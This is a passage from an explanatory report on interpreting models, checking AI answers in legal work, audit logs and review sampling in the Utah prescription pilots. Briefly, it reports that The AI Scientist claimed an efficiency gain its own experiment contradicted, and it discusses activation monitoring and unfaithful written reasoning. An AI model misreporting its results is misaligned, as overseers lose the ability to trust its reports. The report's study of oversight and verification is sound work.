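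According to Anthropic, where the researchers work, most of what a model does doesn't involve the part of the activations that the lens reads. When the researchers blocked that part, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. The lens could therefore help reveal an unstated step in a long legal argument. It may reveal much less when a model recalls what a case decided, correctly or not.

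Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest readings and finds intermediate steps more reliably. They present it as early work, but anyone can try an online demonstration with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model.

### Single neurons

Researchers turned to features because a model's individual neurons, the small units that do much of its computation, seemed uninterpretable. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in one study of a small model, and researchers at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

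Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, and its apparently unrelated activations often turned out to precede the word "boat". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

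*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, reports similar findings. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

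Readable neurons would let researchers study a model directly instead of through a second network that loses information. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have already built graphs of a model's computation from neurons. But an answer can be hard to explain even when the neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, so probes are still useful.

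No single figure measures how much of a model's computation these tools explain. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also wrote short descriptions of neurons and had another model simulate the neurons from these descriptions. When a neuron was switched off, its simulation repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could at most undo, counting only cases where the neuron was strongly active.

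A small share of a model's neurons can still be a huge number. inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed about 286,000. For a 500-token answer, the larger figure is 143 million neuron activations. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a lawyer would need software to pick out the few that mattered, and would then have to trust that selection. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate but has not yet published a result.

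Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to safety work that can produce results within 18 months, including monitoring activations for signs of misbehaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

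### Who can read the activations

A lawyer using a closed commercial model can't read its activations unless the provider exposes them. For this reason, all three user studies used open Llama models, and the online J-lens demonstration uses Qwen, although Anthropic developed the method. A firm that wants such a display can run an open model on its own computers, but the readings would describe that model, not the one behind its usual research tool.

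People in the three user studies planned trips, designed companions or chatted freely, and none of them made legal decisions. A chart of empathy or toxicity would be little help in deciding whether to file a brief or grant a judgment. A more useful legal display might show whether the model had assumed that the user represents the landlord. A lawyer using a closed model can still test for this assumption by swapping sides in the question, and can do the same with any other fact that should not affect the answer.

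## How people use explanations, and what checking costs

Most users see only a model's answer, usually with a few sentences of supporting detail and sometimes links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how the detail and the links affect people's willingness to accept an answer. They call the detail an explanation, meaning an account of why the answer is right, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer.

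### An experiment with 308 people

In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half the responses included a one-paragraph explanation and half included three links, so some had both and some had neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

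| What the response contained | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When answers were shown on their own, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

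Adding an explanation raised people's agreement with the AI by 11 points when it was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Adding links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was, so links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When a response had both, the explanation cancelled most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers that links produced.

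Explanations can still be worth including in a product. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% of questions right with links alone and 74% with links and explanations. Links alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a court filing, but probably not of background reading.

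Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. People used the links about 26% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of this gap may exist because careful people open more links. Most people who opened a link still answered these questions wrong, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. When a link goes to a whole page, readers have to find the relevant sentence themselves. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1).

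Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" but put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which means about half of South Americans live in Brazil. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference.

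Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the response listed sources, others because it went step by step. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

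### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see at once whether it crosses a wall.

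Many problems in computing are also easier to check than to solve. Colouring the points of a network with three colours, so that no two connected points match, can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. One answer may be easy to check when its opposite is not. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a dead end doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a quoted passage can show that a court adopted a rule, but no passage can show that no other court has rejected it.

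Most research on AI explanations has tested lists of the factors that influenced the AI's output. A tool that predicts reoffending might show that it gave most weight to a defendant's age. Even if this explanation is faithful to how the tool works, a judge can't tell from it whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions, though they accept that it may help developers find faults in a system.

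Researchers sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people working with the AI did better than either alone. Both were true in five tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, and neither was true in 21. In the other three, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations.

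Two of those three tasks come from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions. Explanations helped them no more than the AI's answer and confidence score did. This fits the argument, because highlighting the influential words in a review doesn't prove that the review is positive.

Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were published, which weakens their sorting as evidence. The five successes also all involve questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involve predictions about people, so the kind of task may matter as much as the kind of explanation.

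Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) provide a better test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* because they deliberately varied the effort that checking took. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A cash bonus for good work also reduced overreliance. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. That would also explain why so few of Kim's participants opened the links, since they lost nothing if an answer was wrong.

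Citations can also make overreliance worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation. Links reduced overreliance in Kim's experiment, probably because the linked pages tended to contradict the wrong answer, whereas the physicians' citation seemed to support the advice. If a busy doctor doesn't open a citation, or if it appears to agree with the error, it makes the advice more credible without making the error easier to find.

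### Highlights for legal readers

*Towards Explainable AI* (2021), by Norkute and colleagues, tested highlighting in a tool that writes one-sentence summaries of legal complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. Reviewers checked the summaries against the complaints. One version of the tool shaded the complaint's words according to how much attention the model gave them. Another marked wording that the complaint and the summary shared. The shading cut review time from 148 seconds per complaint to 83, but marking shared wording saved no significant time. Only two attorneys took part, and the study did not score the quality of their work. The attorneys also reported trusting the model more, but this does not show that it deserved more trust.

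Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested the same tool in a larger experiment, *Building a Better Lawyer*, with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with the attention shading, the summaries, both or neither.

Students with shading alone took just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% less than students without AI, who took just over 22. Summaries alone saved no significant time, and students with both were slower than those with shading alone. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. The shading had no measurable effect on how students rated the plaintiff's case, how much they wrote about it, or whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint.

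The finding that quality was unchanged needs some qualification. The accuracy test could rule out only differences larger than about 7 percentage points. More importantly, the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged ready to publish, which were 58 of a sample of 100. The study therefore can't show what happens when the AI gets a complaint wrong. Two of its four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although ETH Zurich paid for the experiment and the contract guaranteed academic freedom.

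The students who had only the shading never saw the summary it was meant to explain, so they can't have used it to check the AI. The shading probably just helped them navigate a long document. The highlights in the Default Assistant have a clearer purpose because each one is linked to a particular claim.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is that a check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

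C < p × d × L

Here C is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the answer has the fault, d is the share of such faults that the check catches, and L is the loss if nobody catches the fault.

Suppose an AI-written memo states that a landlord who misses the deadline must repay the whole deposit, and links to a passage in an appeals decision. The lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. There is a 1% chance that the decision doesn't exist, and a 5% chance that it exists but doesn't support the claim. A mistake would cost $10,000 in a court brief, or $500 in a note preparing a colleague for a first meeting with the tenant. With these invented numbers, three possible checks compare like this:

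| Check | Cost | Faults caught | Expected saving, brief | Expected saving, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the case (1 minute) | $5 | All invented cases | $100 | $5 |
| Read the linked passage (3 minutes) | $15 | 70% of unsupported claims | $350 | $17.50 |
| Read the whole decision (20 minutes) | $100 | 90% of unsupported claims | $450 | $22.50 |

For the brief, every check saves more than it costs. Even reading the whole decision instead of the passage prevents another $100 of expected loss for another $85 of the lawyer's time. For the note, reading the passage saves slightly more than it costs, but reading the whole decision would cost more than four times what it saves. If the tool had cited the decision without linking to a passage, a lawyer following the rule would not have checked the note for support. Making a check cheaper can therefore lead to more checking, as in Vasconcelos's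 experiments.

In practice, nobody knows p for a particular answer, and the confidence scores that people might use to estimate it are often high for wrong answers. Part of the loss also falls on other people, so a lawyer who considers the fine but not the harm to the client or the court's wasted time will check too little.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that attorneys now check AI-written briefs because the sanctions for failing to check are worse than the effort of checking. This may be true of most attorneys, but courts keep finding invented citations in lawyers' filings.

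Under the rule, the outlook is worse for people without a lawyer. They may have the most to lose, but checking takes them more effort and catches less because they have no database subscription and little practice at reading court opinions. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems. Most didn't mention any checking, though some of these people may have checked without writing about it. A minority compared answers from several models, which is a weaker check than it seems because models tend to make the same mistakes. Some posted the advice for other users to assess before acting on it.

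*From Process to Evidence* lists five options for a lawyer when a full check would take too much work: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts that are easy to verify, verify everything anyway, or verify what is practical and accept the remaining risk. Splitting up the task often makes the most sense, because some parts of a document take much more work to check than others. Verma suggests that software could cut review time by separating the easy citations from those where someone has to compare the claim with the source.

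### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. The more efficient it makes their work, the more they have to check by hand:

net value = gains in efficiency − cost of checking

Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that language models have no connection to reality and don't show how they reach their answers, and that lawyers have strict duties of honesty, including a duty not to mislead the court. According to eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), which discusses this argument, checking takes skill and ethical attention as well as time.

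In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and supports it by citing a finding that tools made for law firms hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates come from Magesh and colleagues' deliberately hard test of 2024 tools, so they are weak evidence of how much effort it takes to check ordinary work today.

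*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply to Yuvaraj on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues that checking is not new work, because lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and even partners' drafts. It also argues that editing a draft is faster than writing one, and that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. In the comments, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience defended Yuvaraj, pointing out that textbooks and citators don't list invented cases and that establishing that a case doesn't exist can take a long time. The lawyer added that lawyers also have to look for what the AI left out.

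Neither side offers timings of its own, but a few experiments do. The students who used the Default Assistant worked faster and more accurately than those without it, and their times included whatever checking they did. This is enough to show that checking doesn't always cancel the gain. Whether it does depends on the task:

time to prompt + time to check + time to fix errors < time to do the work by hand

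Finding the last payment date in a 55-page file is slow, but checking it takes seconds once the tool shows the page. A lawyer can't check as quickly that no later decision has changed a rule, because they have to repeat the search to be sure. A research memo normally contains both kinds of statement, so a firm couldn't learn much from the average time saved on "legal research".

The paradox also rests on the assumption that checking grows in step with efficiency. Under the cost rule above, the value of a check depends on how likely and how harmful an error is, not on how quickly the AI wrote the text. Faster drafting adds to the work of checking mainly when lawyers use it to produce more text, which contains more statements to check.

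### Interfaces that prompt people to check

Many people don't check unless something prompts them, so designers have tried to build the prompt into the tool. One method is to ask for the user's answer before showing the tool's. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an AI's explanation before forming a view anchored on it. A court reviewer could enter the last payment date before seeing the tool's answer, and look again if the two differ. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance. But a reviewer who answers every question first saves very little time, so the method suits a few decisive questions better than a whole file.

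Encouraging people to question the chatbot seems to help less. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, participants repeated their tasks using prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 47 repeated tasks, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one three times, and in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. The sample is small, but it suggests that a longer conversation can make people more confident in an answer without improving it.

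Warnings also had mixed results in the experiments with hedges and uncertainty scores. Kim and colleagues propose that software should highlight contradictions within an answer and that links should appear above the explanation, but they tested neither idea. The gains would probably be modest, since people in their study still accepted about 70% of wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself, and 68% when links came without an explanation.

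Another approach is to make the AI's choices visible. A summary doesn't show what it leaves out, so a reader can't object to an omission. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed 22 legal professionals a prototype that keeps the full text and fades the words it treats as less important. Readers can skim the dark words but still see and read the faded ones. This matters in law because a small change of wording, such as "will" for "shall", can change what a contract requires.

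Participants expected the prototype to speed up a first reading. Some wanted to know which words it faded and why. Several also worried about skimming in general, which one called "an invitation to [make] mistakes". The demonstration used computing research papers instead of legal documents, and nobody measured whether readers caught more errors. Nielsen's experiment gives some indirect support for fading words, because shading that left the complaint intact saved time while a summary didn't.

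### What lawyers ask for

Lawyers interviewed recently mostly wanted help getting to the original text. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who handle company deals, compliance and other work outside court for *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*. Many used AI for an overview of an unfamiliar industry, for search terms or for a first draft. But 15 of the 18 said their professional accountability makes even small AI errors serious. One said invented material had seemed "logically structured" and highly convincing until a search for the original text found nothing.

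Another lawyer traces each AI statement about a regulation back to the official text. Participants said this can take longer than verifying by hand, which is also Yuvaraj's point. One of Swoopes's participants similarly complained that revising AI drafts took as long as writing from scratch. Others in both studies reported saving a lot of time, mostly on drafting and first readings, where they expected to rework the output anyway.

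No citation tool can meet all of these lawyers' needs. Company records are spread over several public platforms, and some update late. One lawyer explained that when a record is missing, the platform may not have published it yet. A tool that reports finding no lawsuits against a company would be more useful if it also listed the databases it searched and how current each one was.

The lawyers also say they check carefully. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a public defender promised always to check an AI tool's citations, and others planned to watch video evidence themselves after the AI's first pass. Another wanted a rule requiring human checks, because people short of time would be tempted to accept the output without checking it.

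What people do may differ from what they tell an interviewer. Kim's participants opened sources 64% of the time when a researcher was watching over a video call, but 26% of the time in the online experiment. The two groups had different tasks, so observation may not explain the whole gap. A law firm could record how often its own staff open a source before they accept an answer.

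## Audit logs

An audit log is a stored record of what went into an AI system, what the system did and what came out. A firm that recorded which sources its staff opened would have the beginnings of one. Someone can use the log to judge an answer later, perhaps after the vendor has replaced the model.

### What an entry contains

An ordinary chat history keeps the question and the answer, which is too little to investigate an error. This invented entry, for a memo on the tenant's deposit, is more complete:

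| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4212; 12 November 2026, 14:02 |
| User and matter | Associate R.K.; tenant deposit dispute |
| Prompt | "The landlord missed the deadline for returning the deposit. How much must he repay? Cite authority." |
| Hidden instructions | Version 17: "Answer only from the documents supplied. Cite a document for each statement." |
| Model version | ExampleModel 4.1, build of 14 September 2026 |
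| Settings | Temperature 0.2; limit of 800 tokens; web search off |
| Tool calls | Searched the case database for "late return of deposit"; passed three documents to the model |
| Retrieved documents | Deposit statute (fingerprint a41c…), Decision A (7be0…), Decision B (93d5…), all downloaded 12 November 2026 |
| Output | "The landlord had 30 days to return the deposit (statute). Having missed the deadline, he must repay all of it (Decision A). The tenant can also recover legal fees." |
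| Human edits | R.K. added "if he acted in bad faith" to the second sentence and deleted the third |
| Sign-off | Partner, 15:10, after opening Decision A at page 6 |
| Hashes | Previous entry c09e…; this entry 5d72… |

The hidden instructions are text the vendor adds to every question. Changing them can change the answers even if the model stays the same. Customers often can't see them, so a firm may have to ask the vendor to keep dated copies.

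A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a different one. The firm can therefore show later that its copy of Decision A is the one the model received. It still has to keep the copy, because nobody can recreate a document from its hash.

The record of edits shows which mistakes were the model's and which were the lawyer's. If the final memo had contained a false quotation, as the *Farris* brief did, the entry would show whether the tool wrote it or someone added it afterwards.

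### Chained hashes

Whoever runs a log can usually edit it too. A firm facing a complaint might want to change the record of how long a partner spent reviewing a memo. Chaining the hashes makes such a change detectable, because each hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Real systems use a function H such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character hashes. In a toy version with small numbers, suppose each entry records only the minutes spent on review, and its hash is the last two digits of (3 × previous hash + minutes), with a previous hash of 0 for the first entry. The operator then changes entry 3 from 5 minutes to 50.

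| Entry | Minutes | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 5, changed to 50 | 48 | 93 |
| 4 | 8 | 52 | 87 |
| 5 | 21 | 77 | 82 |

If the operator changes only the minutes, anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 3 gets 93, while the log still has 48. Replacing 48 with 93 moves the mismatch to entry 4, because its hash of 52 was calculated from 48. But the operator can also replace the hashes of entries 4 and 5. A computer does this in a moment, and the rebuilt log has no mismatches.

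The trick fails if an outside party has a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the firm had sent 77 to its insurer before the change. The rebuilt log ends in 82, so the insurer would know that somebody had altered it. The insurer doesn't have to see the memos, since a SHA-256 hash of a long document reveals practically nothing about its contents. The firm has to keep sending new hashes, though, because the operator can still rewrite any entries added since the last hash was sent.

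A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If a partner reads for 5 minutes but records 50, the hash is still valid. If the associate asked a chatbot the same question on a personal account, the log has no entry and no visible gap.

### Running the prompt again

Even with a complete log entry, a reviewer who sends the same prompt to the same model may get a different answer, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but the answers can still differ.

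One remaining cause is rounding. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's hardware may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may change too. This can happen even at temperature zero, the setting in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests.

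The search may also return different documents a month later, which is a good reason to log the documents and not just the query. Developers often don't publish the seeds or execution traces that others would need to repeat a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out scientific research and found that developers had released code for 83% of them but seeds or traces for only 38%.

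Once a provider retires a closed model, outsiders can't run it. The firm still has the text in its log, but it can no longer test whether removing a document or changing the tenant's surname would change the advice. Asking a newer model the same question shows only what the newer model would write. A firm that expects a dispute should run these tests while the model is available and log the results. With an open model, the firm can keep a copy of the model and the software that runs it.

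### Linking each claim to its evidence

The entry for the deposit memo lists what happened, but a reader still has to find the passage behind each sentence and work out whether the two decisions agree. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should keep a different kind of record, one that links every claim to specific evidence and labels each link, for example as "supports" or "contradicts". For the model's draft, after a lawyer has checked the links, it might look like this:

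| Claim | Linked evidence | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord had 30 days | Statute, section 4 | Supports the claim |
| He must repay all of the deposit | Decision A, page 6 | Supports it only if he acted in bad faith |
| The tenant can recover legal fees | None | – |

Suppose Decision B orders full repayment whether or not the landlord acted in bad faith, so it conflicts with Decision A. The paper proposes four measures, which would give these results:

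- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- Soundness is the share of citations that support their claim: 1 of 2, or 50%.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports: 0 of 1, because the draft never mentions Decision B.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim, which researchers have to measure with real people.

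The third measure is especially useful in law, where a memo can cite good authority for every sentence and still omit a contrary decision. But the measure counts only conflicts among the sources the system retrieved, so a contrary decision that the search missed wouldn't lower the score.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the weakness of ordinary logs with The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It reported that a method made training more efficient, although its own experiment had used 23% more computation and taken 18% longer. The logs contained the code and the results, but outside evaluators still spent hours working out how the system had arrived at its claim. They would have found the problem much faster with a record linking the claim to those two figures.

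The paper also proposes storing the system's reasoning steps so that reviewers can see why it chose a conclusion. This part of the proposal is weaker, because steps that a language model writes may be no more faithful than any other chain of thought. The links record what supports a conclusion, but not what influenced the system to reach it.

### Finding which agent made the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One searches the web, another writes notes on the results, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. An unsupported sentence in the report could have started with any of them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used logs to trace such errors in three open-source systems.

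The method works backwards from the report. For each sentence with a citation problem, a language model compares the sentence with the material the orchestrator received. If the material doesn't support the sentence, the orchestrator invented something. If the material does support it, the model checks whether the orchestrator relied on uncited notes, dropped the citations or kept too few of them. If the model finds none of these errors, the method finds the note that the sentence came from and tests the agent that wrote it, continuing until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

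The log is essential here because it records what each agent received. The researchers also used it to identify web addresses the system had never retrieved. They read the logged pages instead of downloading them again, which avoided paywalls and pages that had changed.

The results for Nvidia's AI-Q, on 20 research tasks, show why tracing is useful:

| Agent in AI-Q | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
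|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher (writes notes) | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher (summarises search results) | 62.0% | 0.4% |

The researcher agent made mistakes far more often than the orchestrator, but much of what it wrote never reached the report, so a developer who looked only at the first column would have started with the wrong agent. About 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, which are sentences that the agent's input didn't support. The rest were citation problems.

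The method probably overstates the orchestrator's share, though. It stops at the first error it finds, so if the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, it counts only the orchestrator's error. The automatic labels are also imperfect, matching the human labels on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs on 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes raised the share to 69.7%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so chance may explain some of the gain. Both repairs take little effort, and neither reduced the quality of the reports.

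### Sampling cases in Utah

A lawyer checking a memo needs only a small part of its log entry, mainly the sources. A supervisor with thousands of entries can't read them all and has to choose a sample. Utah is trying sampling with prescriptions.

Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

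Other accounts describe the stages differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first stage as 250 requests for each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second stage will sample only 10% of cases.

The first stage gives the state a baseline. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic has also publicised a 97% figure, which appears to count a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. A second physician looked at a case only when the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent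 review.

Agreement rates don't distinguish harmless disagreements from dangerous ones. Doctronic therefore also rated its disagreements by medical risk. According to a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none was rated above "minor-to-moderate".

Random sampling works well for estimating how often common errors occur, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five of the renewals are unsafe. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance. Once a physician finds one case, the company can search the log for similar ones instead of waiting for more to appear in the sample. For example, if the system missed a dangerous interaction between two medicines, the company can search for every patient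 who takes both.

A second Utah pilot moves through the stages faster. Nolla Health's system issues new prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that physicians approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the system issues them and review those of the next 500 or so afterward. After that, they check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

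The consumer group Public Citizen, citing medical scholarship, objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous" (Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026)). This is a fair description of the last stage. If a patient's unsafe renewal falls outside the sample, the log helps only after the harm. Whether sampling is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how quickly someone would notice them, so it is easier to justify for acne creams than for blood pressure drugs.

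### What a log can't show

The agreement with Doctronic includes a promise to log every decision point, "ensuring full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". A log can show that the system asked about side effects, checked for interactions and approved the renewal. If an ordinary program rejected a request because the medicine was not on the permitted list, the log can also record the actual reason. But if a language model classified a patient's symptoms as harmless, the log contains only the model's input, its output and perhaps some written reasoning. It doesn't show which of the patient's answers led to that classification.

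The same is true when a court reconstructs how a false statement got into a brief. From the log entry for the deposit memo, the court could learn what the associate asked, which documents the model received, what it wrote, and whether the partner opened the decision before signing. That is usually enough to decide whether the lawyers were careless, even if the court doesn't know why the model left out the bad-faith condition.

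Saving the model's activations as well would take far more space than saving the text alone. Llama 2 13B produces 5,120 numbers per token in each of its 40 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.4 megabytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for a 10,000-token exchange whose text takes up about 50 kilobytes. There is little reason to store the activations while the model is available, because running it again on the same text produces nearly the same ones, and someone would have to interpret them in either case.

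### Storage, privacy and confidentiality

The text of a log takes up little storage space. Documents take up more, but a firm can save each one once and refer to it by its hash. Confidentiality is a more serious problem than storage, because a complete log collects clients' secrets and lawyers' strategy in one place, where hackers or opponents may try to get them.

Courts can also override a company's plans to delete chats. *The New York Times* and others sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep saving new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats from users who were not parties to the case, with identifying details removed. District Judge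 Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Two rulings from February 2026 concern people's own chats about their legal problems. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare material about his defence without instruction from his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work kept the material from prosecutors. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose user data to the authorities. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge treated it as her own preparation for the case and did not equate typing it into ChatGPT with disclosing it to an opponent.

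The rulings conflict less than they may seem to, because Warner represented herself while Heppner had lawyers. Rakoff indicated that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. Both rulings are trial-court decisions that other judges don't have to follow, so a client who discusses a case with a public chatbot is taking a risk.

To limit the damage, law firms can keep prompts and drafts, which reveal strategy, apart from sign-offs and review times, which a supervisor or court is more likely to need. They can also include a hash of each client document in the hash chain instead of the document itself. When a firm no longer has to keep a document, it can delete the document without breaking the chain.

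## Legal duties to record, explain and check

Law firms can mostly decide what to log, but in the European Union the makers and users of some AI systems will soon have less choice. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, including some that judges use and some that help officials decide benefit claims. The European Commission's *AI Act* page cites the black-box problem as one reason for the law, because it can make unfair treatment hard to detect.

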